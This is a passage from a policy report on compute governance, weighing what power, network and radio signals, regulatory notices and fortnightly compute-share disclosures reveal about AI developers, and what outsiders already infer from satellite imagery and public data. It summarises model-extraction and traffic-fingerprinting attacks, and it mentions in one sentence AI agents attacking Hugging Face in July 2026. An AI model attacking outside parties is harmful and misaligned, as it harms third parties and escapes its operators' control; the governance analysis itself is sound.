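Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled the current supplied to one H200 about 200,000 times a second and trained a program to recognize idling and serving users, and to flag anything else. The program caught all 188 bursts of training that occurred during serving, the shortest about five seconds long, usually within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Records this detailed could show how often a company retrains a model while it is in use. But the experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about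 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

### Recovering a model's structure from physical signals

Security researchers have used similar signals to learn about the model itself. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable can reveal the structure of the neural network the chip is running. The sensor had to sit right beside the cable.

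The range has since grown. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), recovered the structure of models from the faint radio signals that graphics chips give off, at distances of up to six meters and through walls. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and the settings of each layer, such as its width, with 94.0% accuracy. The signals carry this information because different layers use the chip's memory in different ways. They did not recover the weights, although Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that has done so from physical signals.

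Spying on a frontier training run would be much harder. Xiao and colleagues tested five consumer graphics cards, each using a whole model to produce answers rather than training one. In a large cluster, thousands of chips give off signals at once. If a developer spreads each copy of a model over 128 chips, a single chip handles less than 1% of it, so even a perfect recording of that chip's signals would capture only a small part of the model's activity. An outsider would also have to get within a few meters of the machines.

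Monitoring could remove that last obstacle. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp their sensor around the chip's power supply cable, as Maia and colleagues did. An inspector allowed to install such sensors would be closer to the chip and get a cleaner signal than an attacker in the corridor, and could put them on many chips. Nobody seems to have tested how much of a large model's structure those recordings would reveal. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that fast power recordings are harmless just because a regulator wants them only for classification.

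### Does the "non-confidential" claim hold?

Heim and colleagues list several signs that a provider could use to recognise large-scale training, including a pattern of network communication that matches a particular form of parallelism. LLMPrism infers the customer's set-up from the same pattern. A provider that uses this pattern to classify jobs must therefore collect data that could also reveal the set-up, even if the customer chose to withhold it. A classifier that outputs only yes or no would hide the set-up from the regulator, but the provider could still work it out.

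How a model is divided among chips is probably not very valuable to a rival in itself, and some developers publish this information. It matters more as a step toward estimating the model's size. Heim and colleagues list a model's architecture among the details that a provider could almost never check without some knowledge of the customer's code or data. But the gradient calculation suggests that a provider that has seen neither may be able to estimate one important part of the architecture, the number of parameters.

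The claim is more convincing for billing records and for chip readings taken once a second. An analyst can use these to estimate compute roughly and to guess fairly reliably whether a job is training. But the result with ten model architectures suggests that even slow readings can contain some information about design. Providers treat this data as non-confidential today, but a skilled analyst might learn more from it than that label implies.

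Of the methods in the table below, only the network analysis has evidence from a large commercial platform.

| Signal | Sampling rate | What it reveals | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow records (Jiang and colleagues) | One record per flow; one minute of records is enough | Which chips share a job, how the developer divides the model, timing of each step | At scale: in use on a commercial platform, with tests on up to 2,880 chips |
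| Volume of gradient traffic | Total per training step | Number of parameters, if the assumptions hold | Calculation only |
| Nine standard chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Once a second | Whether a job is training | Experiments on machines with up to eight chips |
| Power draw of a whole facility (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least twice a second | Length of a training step, and so whether training is under way | Simulation only |
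| Current to one chip (Kimpson) | About 200,000 times a second | Bursts of training as short as five seconds | Laboratory, one chip and a very small model |
| Current to one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Ten million times a second | Training, inference or non-AI work | Laboratory, one chip |
| Radio signals from a chip (Xiao and colleagues) | Continuous recording | Number, types and settings of layers | Laboratory, single consumer graphics cards running finished models |

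## What dates, forecasts and compute shares reveal about company plans

Network traffic and power readings mostly give clues about a model. Some compute rules also require the company behind it to report when its training runs start and stop, what it plans to do next, and how it divides its chips between research and customers. These reports need only a few lines and no sensors, but a rival might find them more useful than any recording of a chip's power use.

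### When a run starts and stops

Suppose an official learns that a company will start a training run on March 1, using 4 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilization, the run takes 116 days and ends around June 25. At 50% utilization it would take 93 days, and at 30% it would take 154. The official can therefore narrow the end of training to a window of about two months without seeing any release plan.

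The gap between the end of training and the release is harder to predict. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, but other models have come out faster. An official who receives notices for several years can compare past end dates with public launches to learn each company's usual gap, which makes later notices easier to interpret. The planned amount of compute is a weaker clue to the release date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from first plans to a product.

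Short stops in a training run reveal little about a company's plans because they are routine. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, most of them from hardware faults. A stop of several weeks reveals more, because it probably delays the release, but the date alone doesn't show whether the run failed, the money ran out or the managers changed their minds. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to coordinated slowdowns by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning and its work on its next Astra model after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI announced the pause, but a rival who had seen only that the chips were idle could easily have concluded that a run had failed.

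When a paused run resumes, a revised end date helps narrow down why it stopped. If a run stops on day 60 for two weeks and the end date moves by two weeks, the company has probably continued from a saved copy of the model. If the end date moves by 74 days, the company has probably started again from the beginning.

Companies sometimes publish facts of this kind themselves. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that in late 2026 OpenAI released the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so falling perplexity shows progress from one model to the next. OpenAI chose to publish this, so it was not a leak, but someone who also had the dates of OpenAI's runs could begin to match runs with results.

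### The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly notices

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports under Executive Order 14110 regular. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to email BIS if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

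- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The network speed was three times the figure in the order. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, so reporting a planned cluster would also have revealed a purchase or lease worth billions of dollars. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

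Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each covered plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions. The company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions had to cover the topics listed in the executive order but "may not be limited to" these. Most of what a company disclosed would therefore have depended on what officials chose to ask.

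Even the short emails could have revealed a good deal, because the periods they cover overlap. A run planned for September should appear in both the April and July notices. If the October notice still lists it as planned, the run is behind schedule. If that notice omits it and the company has not carried it out, the company has cancelled it. A company that cancels a cluster might have been unable to get the money, chips or electricity.

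After a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Even that confirmation would reveal that the company planned no training run above 10^26 operations and no large new cluster for the next half-year. This would be awkward for a company that was telling investors to expect a much larger model.

Removing names would have done little to hide companies' identities. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With so few, a drop from four to three in a published count of planned runs could identify one company, especially if the press had already reported that the company was in trouble.

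BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. However, its stated purpose was as broad as the order's, and included finding out whether the government should stimulate the development of particular types of model. Officials working on that question need to know companies' plans, so there would be a leak only if the plans reached someone else.

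The rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. But BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not change, and had used it in January 2024 to send companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects. A later administration could probably ask similar questions for as long as the Act's survey powers remained in force.

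### Why forecasts are more sensitive than records of finished runs

Someone who sees a company's forecast still has time to act on it. A rival that knows about a launch planned for October can move its own launch up to September. A chip seller or landlord who knows that a company must have 100,000 chips running by a certain date can hold out for a higher price. The record of a finished run gives them no such opportunity, and it loses much of its value once the model is on sale and outsiders can test it.

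A rival usually learns more from a leaked plan than from a leaked figure for the compute behind a released model, because outsiders can often estimate that figure already, while only a few managers may know the plan. The plan also shows what those managers believe. A company that plans a training run ten times larger than its last one presumably expects to find the money and expects the larger model to be worth the expense.

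Forecasts are less accurate because plans change. The proposed rule also did not define how firm a plan had to be before a company reported it. If a company risks a penalty for leaving a run out but not for listing one that never happens, it has a reason to list everything it is considering. That would make the forecast less useful to both the regulator and a rival who stole it.

Regulators want forecasts so that they can prepare before a dangerous model exists. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) write in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that one advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate training compute in advance. Sixteen companies voluntarily accepted a version of this idea when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield (2025) describes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. They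 promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. They may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if the harm of publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit, but they should share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Another Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies report on training runs by their foreign customers. According to Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, a cloud company would have had to file a report within 15 days of learning of a transaction that could result in a powerful model with dangerous capabilities. The report would have had to identify the customer and give the compute, the expected start and end dates, and the measures protecting the weights. Cloud companies would also have had to make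 their foreign resellers report runs by the same criteria.

The cloud company files these forecasts, but they describe its customer's plans. It already knows how many machines the customer has rented and for how long. It may not know when the customer means to finish training, so it might have to ask. The rule could therefore leak information to a competitor before anything reached the government, because, as Fist points out, the American cloud company often competes with the customer. His example is a French AI company that may not want its American provider to track what kinds of models it is developing.

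That worry comes partly from a requirement to report "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". The wording is garbled and may mean either the model of the chip, which the provider would already know, or the AI model itself, which is much more sensitive. The proposal also set no compute threshold of its own, so a cautious cloud company might have reported runs that the government had no interest in.

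Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. The proposal's customer identity checks also rested on an order President Trump issued in 2021. Neither part of the proposal appears to have become a final rule.

### The date of a notice to the European Commission

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. According to recital 112, training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before a run ends that the model will cross the threshold.

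An event at the company triggers an EU notice, so the date of the notice shows roughly when the event happened. The dates of the American quarterly notices would have revealed nothing, because they were fixed.

This estimate is more precise for larger clusters. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission only after a run crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about three days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. A notice dated March 15 would then mean that the model crossed the threshold in the first half of March and that training began at most three days earlier. On Meta's 16,384 chips, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 18 days to reach the threshold.

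A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, however, knows well before training starts that the run will pass 10^25. Its two weeks to notify begin when it knows this, probably at about the time it settles the run's budget. The date of the notice then reflects a management decision, and the notice itself is a forecast. The Commission could tell from the content whether the run was already under way or had only been approved, but someone who saw only the date could not.

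A single notice from a leading developer reveals little about scale, because 10^25 FLOP is small by its standards. A series of notices would show how many large models it is preparing, possibly including some that it later abandons. A company's first notice shows that it has found the chips and the money to join the small group of developers training models of this size.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in this category, while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission added a model before its launch, the public would learn of it from the list. The Commission could avoid that by waiting until the launch to list the model, and the EU's confidentiality duties would still cover the notice itself.

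### Fortnightly compute shares

Nobody yet requires companies to publish how they divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that they do so. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and they want outsiders to be able to check that the companies have done this.

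Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, with the hours used and the type of chip. For a research job, the log would also record who owned it, which code and datasets it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it started. For a job serving customers, it would record the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens, whether the results fed back into training, and the text of the conversation unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep it.

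Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories, and every two weeks or so the company would publish

- its estimated compute shares;
- how it made and audited the estimate, with the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve;
- the ratios it used to convert different types of chip into a common unit;
- descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

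In the proposal's illustrative disclosure, 19% of compute serves customers, 64% goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but its results feed back into training, and the proposal counts it towards capabilities.

A third-party auditor would check the disclosure, and to do so properly would need to see much of the log, including code, datasets and perhaps customers' conversations. The auditor could therefore see almost everything the company does, even though the public would see only a few percentages. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of related proposals, recommends auditors with extensive access, "acting like privileged internal employees".

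### From 19% to a number of chips

The percentages do not include the size of the fleet, but a rival can often estimate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the power capacity the company disclosed. It also estimates that Anthropic probably had more than one million at the end of 2025.

If an imaginary company has exactly one million chips and 19% of them serve customers, those 190,000 chips provide about 64 million chip-hours over the 336 hours in a fortnight. Adding the 2% that feeds back into training would bring the number to 210,000 chips. The 64% used for capabilities research is 640,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a fortnight, or eight times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This is an upper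 limit for any training run in that period, because the 64% also includes experiments and data generation.

An investor would be more interested in costs. Suppose the company's quarterly revenue is $10 billion. *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (CzechCrunch, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, gives that figure for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. The 190,000 chips serving customers provide 420 million chip-hours over 92 days, so each chip-hour brings in about $24. If a chip costs $2 an hour, serving customers costs $840 million, or 8% of revenue, and capabilities research costs $2.8 billion. At $4 an hour, both costs double.

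This split reveals much more about a company's finances than its total loss. A company that loses money because of research could become profitable by cutting that research, but one that loses money on every customer could not. Investors already receive revenue and operating losses each quarter, but they would have to guess the split. The figures here are not an estimate for OpenAI, whose real compute shares are unknown and whose fleet is probably larger.

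If the guess about the fleet's size is 30% too high, every chip count based on it is also 30% too high. Changes in the shares can be informative without that guess. In the proposal, "idle" includes new racks that the company has not yet started to use. The table shows what would happen if our imaginary company received 100,000 new chips, or if 85,000 of its research chips broke down instead.

| Category | Before | 100,000 new chips arrive | 85,000 research chips break down |
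|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 17.3% | 19% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| Idle | 7% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |

The idle share rises by the same amount in both cases. But when new chips arrive, every other share shrinks by the same proportion, because the total has grown. A rival could divide 19 by 17.3 and conclude that the fleet had grown by 10%. When the company switches on the new racks, the category that grows shows what it bought them for. In practice, other things would change in the same fortnight, so the pattern would be less clear.

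The conversion ratios could reveal a new supplier. If a company that had always used Nvidia chips published a ratio for one of Google's, rivals would know it had Google chips.

The project descriptions would also gradually reveal most of the company's research agenda outside capabilities, much of which is probably safety research. If the draw can pick the same project more than once, a project that uses 10% of the compute in its category has a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that uses 1% has only a 26% chance, but it is almost certain to appear at least once in a year of 26 reports. Readers could also estimate each project's size from how often it appeared.

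Release dates are harder to infer from compute shares. If a company moves chips from experiments to a large training run, the chips stay in the same category, so the shares would not show the start of the run. A launch might show as a jump in the customer share, but the public would already know about it by then.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error in this example would be 60,000 chips, almost a third of the estimate for customers. If an honest company made the same mistakes every fortnight, its figures would still show changes quite accurately. Dean and Larsen also want companies to report the figures in financial disclosures or through another channel with real legal liability, which would make them more reliable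 for rivals as well.

Markets might react to a change before anyone has worked out what it means. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a report on October 8, 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, when investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. The stated reason for the gap was that the two figures treated sales through cloud partners differently. Stock in the computing company CoreWeave fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, though the newsletter notes that this sequence does not establish a cause. Compute shares depend on definitions at least as much as revenue does.

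Revealing compute shares would leave a rival with as much reason to race as before, and perhaps more, because it would learn that a competitor uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research but would get none of the results. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues for making almost all AI research public immediately, because companies would have little reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them right away. That argument does not apply to compute shares, which can be disclosed without sharing any algorithms.

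### Whether delay or merged categories would help

A three-month delay would remove most of the value of the idle share, since the new racks would probably be running by then. It would do little to hide the company's costs, because quarterly results also come out late and an investor could match old shares with old revenue. It also wouldn't hide a change of strategy that lasted a year.

Delaying the release of compute figures makes it harder for the public to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. In 13 weeks, 640,000 research chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations, so a company could break its promise and finish a very large run before the figures came out. An auditor with access to current figures could still notice in time.

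Merging the categories works better against rivals. Suppose the company published only two figures, 66% for capabilities and 34% for everything else. A rival would know that at most 340,000 chips served customers, but would have to guess the actual number. If the company bought 100,000 more chips and used none of them for capabilities, the capabilities share would fall from 66% to 60%. Moving 60,000 existing chips from capabilities to customers would cause the same drop, so the rival could not tell whether the company had bought chips or changed its strategy.

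The company could appear to cut its research just by leaving new racks switched off, and the public could not tell this from a real cut either. That is a serious problem for a disclosure meant to show whether a company is slowing down. Counting only working chips would fix this, because the capabilities share would be 660,000 out of 930,000, or 71%, both before and after the delivery. The disclosure would not reveal the new racks until the company used them, though the auditor would have to confirm that they were idle.

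Whether the 19% should be public depends on which rule it is used to check. Checking a cap on capabilities research requires only the capabilities share, so publishing the customer share would leak information unnecessarily. AI Futures Project also suggests a minimum customer share of perhaps 70%. To check compliance with that rule, the public would need to know whether the company had reached 70%, but not how far above 70% it was.

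Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats the auditor's check as essential and publication as desirable but less necessary. If the compute shares went only to the auditor, rivals and investors could not make these estimates. But they would have to take the auditor's word that a competitor had slowed down, and the auditor would still hold the full log.

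## What outsiders can already work out without monitoring

A leaked record does its owner little harm if it repeats public knowledge. If someone stole a regulator's file on OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, the address in it would be useless to a rival, because OpenAI talks openly about the site and anyone can buy a satellite photograph of it. The number of chips would be more useful, but only to the extent that it improved on the rival's own best estimate.

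How much a rival can work out without monitoring depends on who the rival is. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells private companies a model of data-center activity, based partly on satellite images, for forecasting and business intelligence. A competitor that can afford such services probably knows more than free estimates show.

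### Counting chips from above

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed free estimates. The *Methodology* for its data-center database describes a search that begins with news reports, company announcements and social media. The researchers sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center. They buy satellite images of each site and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

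Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment shows how much power a site can handle. The researchers count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment

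IT power is the power that goes to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from everything else in the building.

Permit applications give outsiders some of the missing details. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators run on diesel, and the application states the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. The grid operator MISO has also reported large new loads, many of them data centers.

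Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene put total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI often assumes that a building needs 1.4 MW for every 1 MW that reaches the computers, which would leave 105 MW for computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 2.1 kilowatts for each Nvidia GB200 chip, so a building full of them would hold about 50,000. The lowest and highest power figures would give 48,000 and 65,000 chips.

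The method has done well in the few comparisons with known figures. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit implied about 212 MW. Where they could compare the model only with another estimate, its results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. Those results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

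Mistakes can be much larger when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of its size. A standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

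Reporting that a large American cluster exists, as Executive Order 14110 required, would therefore often add little. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so even notice six months ahead would usually arrive when the walls were already up. The same methods work on sites abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

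A satellite cannot show who is using the chips. AI developers rent much of their computing power, and the rental arrangements for a particular building are often secret. A cloud company's customer list could therefore reveal more than the addresses and sizes of all its buildings.

### Company fleets and public remarks

Estimating a developer's whole fleet requires other sources. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, in chips equivalent to an H100:

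| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI, cloud customers and other work.

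Epoch AI checked the OpenAI figure against the company's cloud spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million chips at the end of that year, only 6% below the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, however, the estimate based on spending is 506,000 chips and the one based on power is 384,000. Neither method counts OpenAI's chips directly, so these comparisons show only whether the two estimates agree.

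The figure for Anthropic's capacity is less certain. It rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Although the memo was leaked, it is now part of the baseline of what outsiders can work out without monitoring.

Chip sales show how much hardware is reaching the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Sales figures do not show which developer will use the chips, since Google rents some of its computing capacity to others, including Anthropic.

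Executives sometimes publicly announce information that rivals would want. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of more than 100,000 for the hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra. The article's headline refers to chips, but its text in one place refers to server racks. Each rack of that type holds 72 chips, so the figure could mean more than 100,000 chips or more than 7.2 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resolved the ambiguity by saying that this was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips.

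Executives are vaguer about dates. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects public statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive saying on March 12, 2026 that the company was training at Abilene what he thought would be the best model in the world. The page says he probably meant GPT-6. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch on September 3. If he did mean GPT-6, a rival had almost six months' warning but did not know when the run had started or would end.

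### Where estimates of training compute run out

When a developer discloses neither its hardware use nor its model's size and training data, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the method. For each test, the researchers fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute they know. They then use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model they are studying, and combine the estimates from many tests.

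This procedure estimates how much compute a typical developer would have needed to reach those scores. A developer with better methods needs less, so the procedure would overestimate its model's compute. The researchers try to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by their 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. In its table comparing open and closed models, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate Speculative. Taken literally, the range runs from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27, which spans both the EU's 10^25 threshold and the former American threshold of 10^26. The label applies to the least certain of a model's recorded compute, size and data, so the compute estimate may be more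 precise than the label suggests. The label is Confident for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in the same week it released GPT-5.

The entries for most newer closed models contain no compute figure, including those for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 through 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A figure may be missing only because the researchers didn't attempt an estimate. But in its survey of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found that several developers had released too little information for a direct estimate. An official compute figure for one of these models would give outsiders a great deal of information that they can't work out today.

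### Prices, answers and encrypted traffic

Anyone who uses a model can see its price and measure its speed, and both depend partly on its size. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and rents H100s at $2 an hour. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% of peak speed for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. At 5%, the price would cover the computing cost of a model with up to 450 billion active parameters, and at 20%, up to 1.8 trillion. The actual model could be far smaller if the company has a high profit margin, or larger if it sells at a loss.

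Speed is a similarly weak clue to a model's size. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read all the active parameters from memory. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so at 100 tokens per second they could serve a model with at most about 270 billion active parameters of one byte each. With 32 chips the limit would be four times higher, and a customer doesn't know how many chips are in use. Some systems also produce several tokens each time they read the parameters, which raises the limit further.

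The online commentator Vladimir Nesov estimates model size from the memory that serving hardware needs. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 probably have "multiple trillions" of total parameters. He gives no range, and the phrase could mean two trillion or eight trillion.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how customers could still measure a language model's width exactly. Before the model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the width. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h full sets of scores, from different prompts, can count those ways and so find h.

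For less than $20, the researchers found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Even an exact width is not enough to calculate the number of parameters, which also depends on the number of layers.

Encrypted traffic can still reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied an eavesdropper who sees only the size, timing and direction of the packets between a user and a model. They sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each, and trained a classifier on the traffic. It identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, and with 92.2% accuracy when there were 20 candidate models. In a separate test,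 rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The most useful signal was the pattern of bursts in which the answer arrived. It reflects how fast the model runs, how it splits words into tokens and what it tends to write. The classifier could even distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter network, because one had received further training in scientific reasoning.

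These tests used only small open models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own server. A commercial service, by contrast, handles many users at once and may change its software without notice. The eavesdropper also needs sample traffic from every candidate model, so the attack can recognize a known model but cannot measure the size of a new one. A rival might use the attack to find out whose model powers another company's product, but would learn almost nothing about how the developer trained that model.

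### Four facts compared

The table compares what outsiders can learn about a leading developer's closed models with what monitoring could add.

| Fact | What outsiders can work out | What monitoring would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Often within a factor of 1.4 at a large, visible site; the user may be unknown | Little about large sites; much more about hidden sites and tenants |
| Model size | Rough guesses for most recent models | A lot from detailed network records; less from total compute alone |
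| Training dates | Occasional remarks that a run is under way | Exact start and end dates, possibly months in advance |
| Division of computing | Rough annual shares for OpenAI; very little for Google DeepMind | Current figures, in as much detail as the rule requires |

Timing matters most for the last two facts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between serving users and R&D, but Epoch AI published this in September 2026, more than eight months after the year ended. A fortnightly disclosure would be far more up to date.

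### When one official figure completes the rest

This comparison treats each fact separately, but a developer could fairly object that rivals combine them. Several weak public clues can produce a strong estimate when a precise official figure is added to them.

GPT-6 Astra shows how this could happen. One GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second. If a rival knows only that training took between 30 and 150 days, at 20% to 60% of peak speed, its estimate of training compute ranges from 1.3 × 10^26 to 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 15. If the rival then obtains a notice with start and end dates 90 days apart, the range narrows to between 3.9 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of three, even if the notice doesn't mention chips or compute.

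An official who received those dates in the spring might have judged them fairly harmless, but they became much more revealing in September, when OpenAI's president described the size of the cluster. A regulator therefore cannot settle how sensitive a record is when it arrives, because later public statements can change what a reader could infer from it.

Company accounts can also help outsiders estimate how AI developers divide their compute spending. In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Outsiders could already estimate the cost of the final training runs, because both companies publish most of their models. Denain and Wu combined this information and estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments,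 synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu would like to study more companies, but reliable figures for compute spending are hard to get.

The official totals left the other half of the calculation uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, a wide range relative to the company's total of $141 million. Z.ai's total covered computing services from other companies but not the cost of its own hardware. A precise figure improves an estimate most when it replaces the input with the largest error. Exact dates for GPT-6 Astra's training, by contrast, would barely improve a rival's estimate of the model's size.

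## Who could use the information, and what harm could follow

The harm from a leaked record depends on who reads it. A cloud company that learns a customer's plans might raise its prices, while a foreign intelligence service might use the same plans to decide when to break in. Most of the harms in this section are plausible, but few have a documented example. US authorities have charged people with trading on reports stolen from a government filing system, but no public case seems to show anyone misusing compute records that a developer gave to a regulator.

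### A provider that also builds AI models

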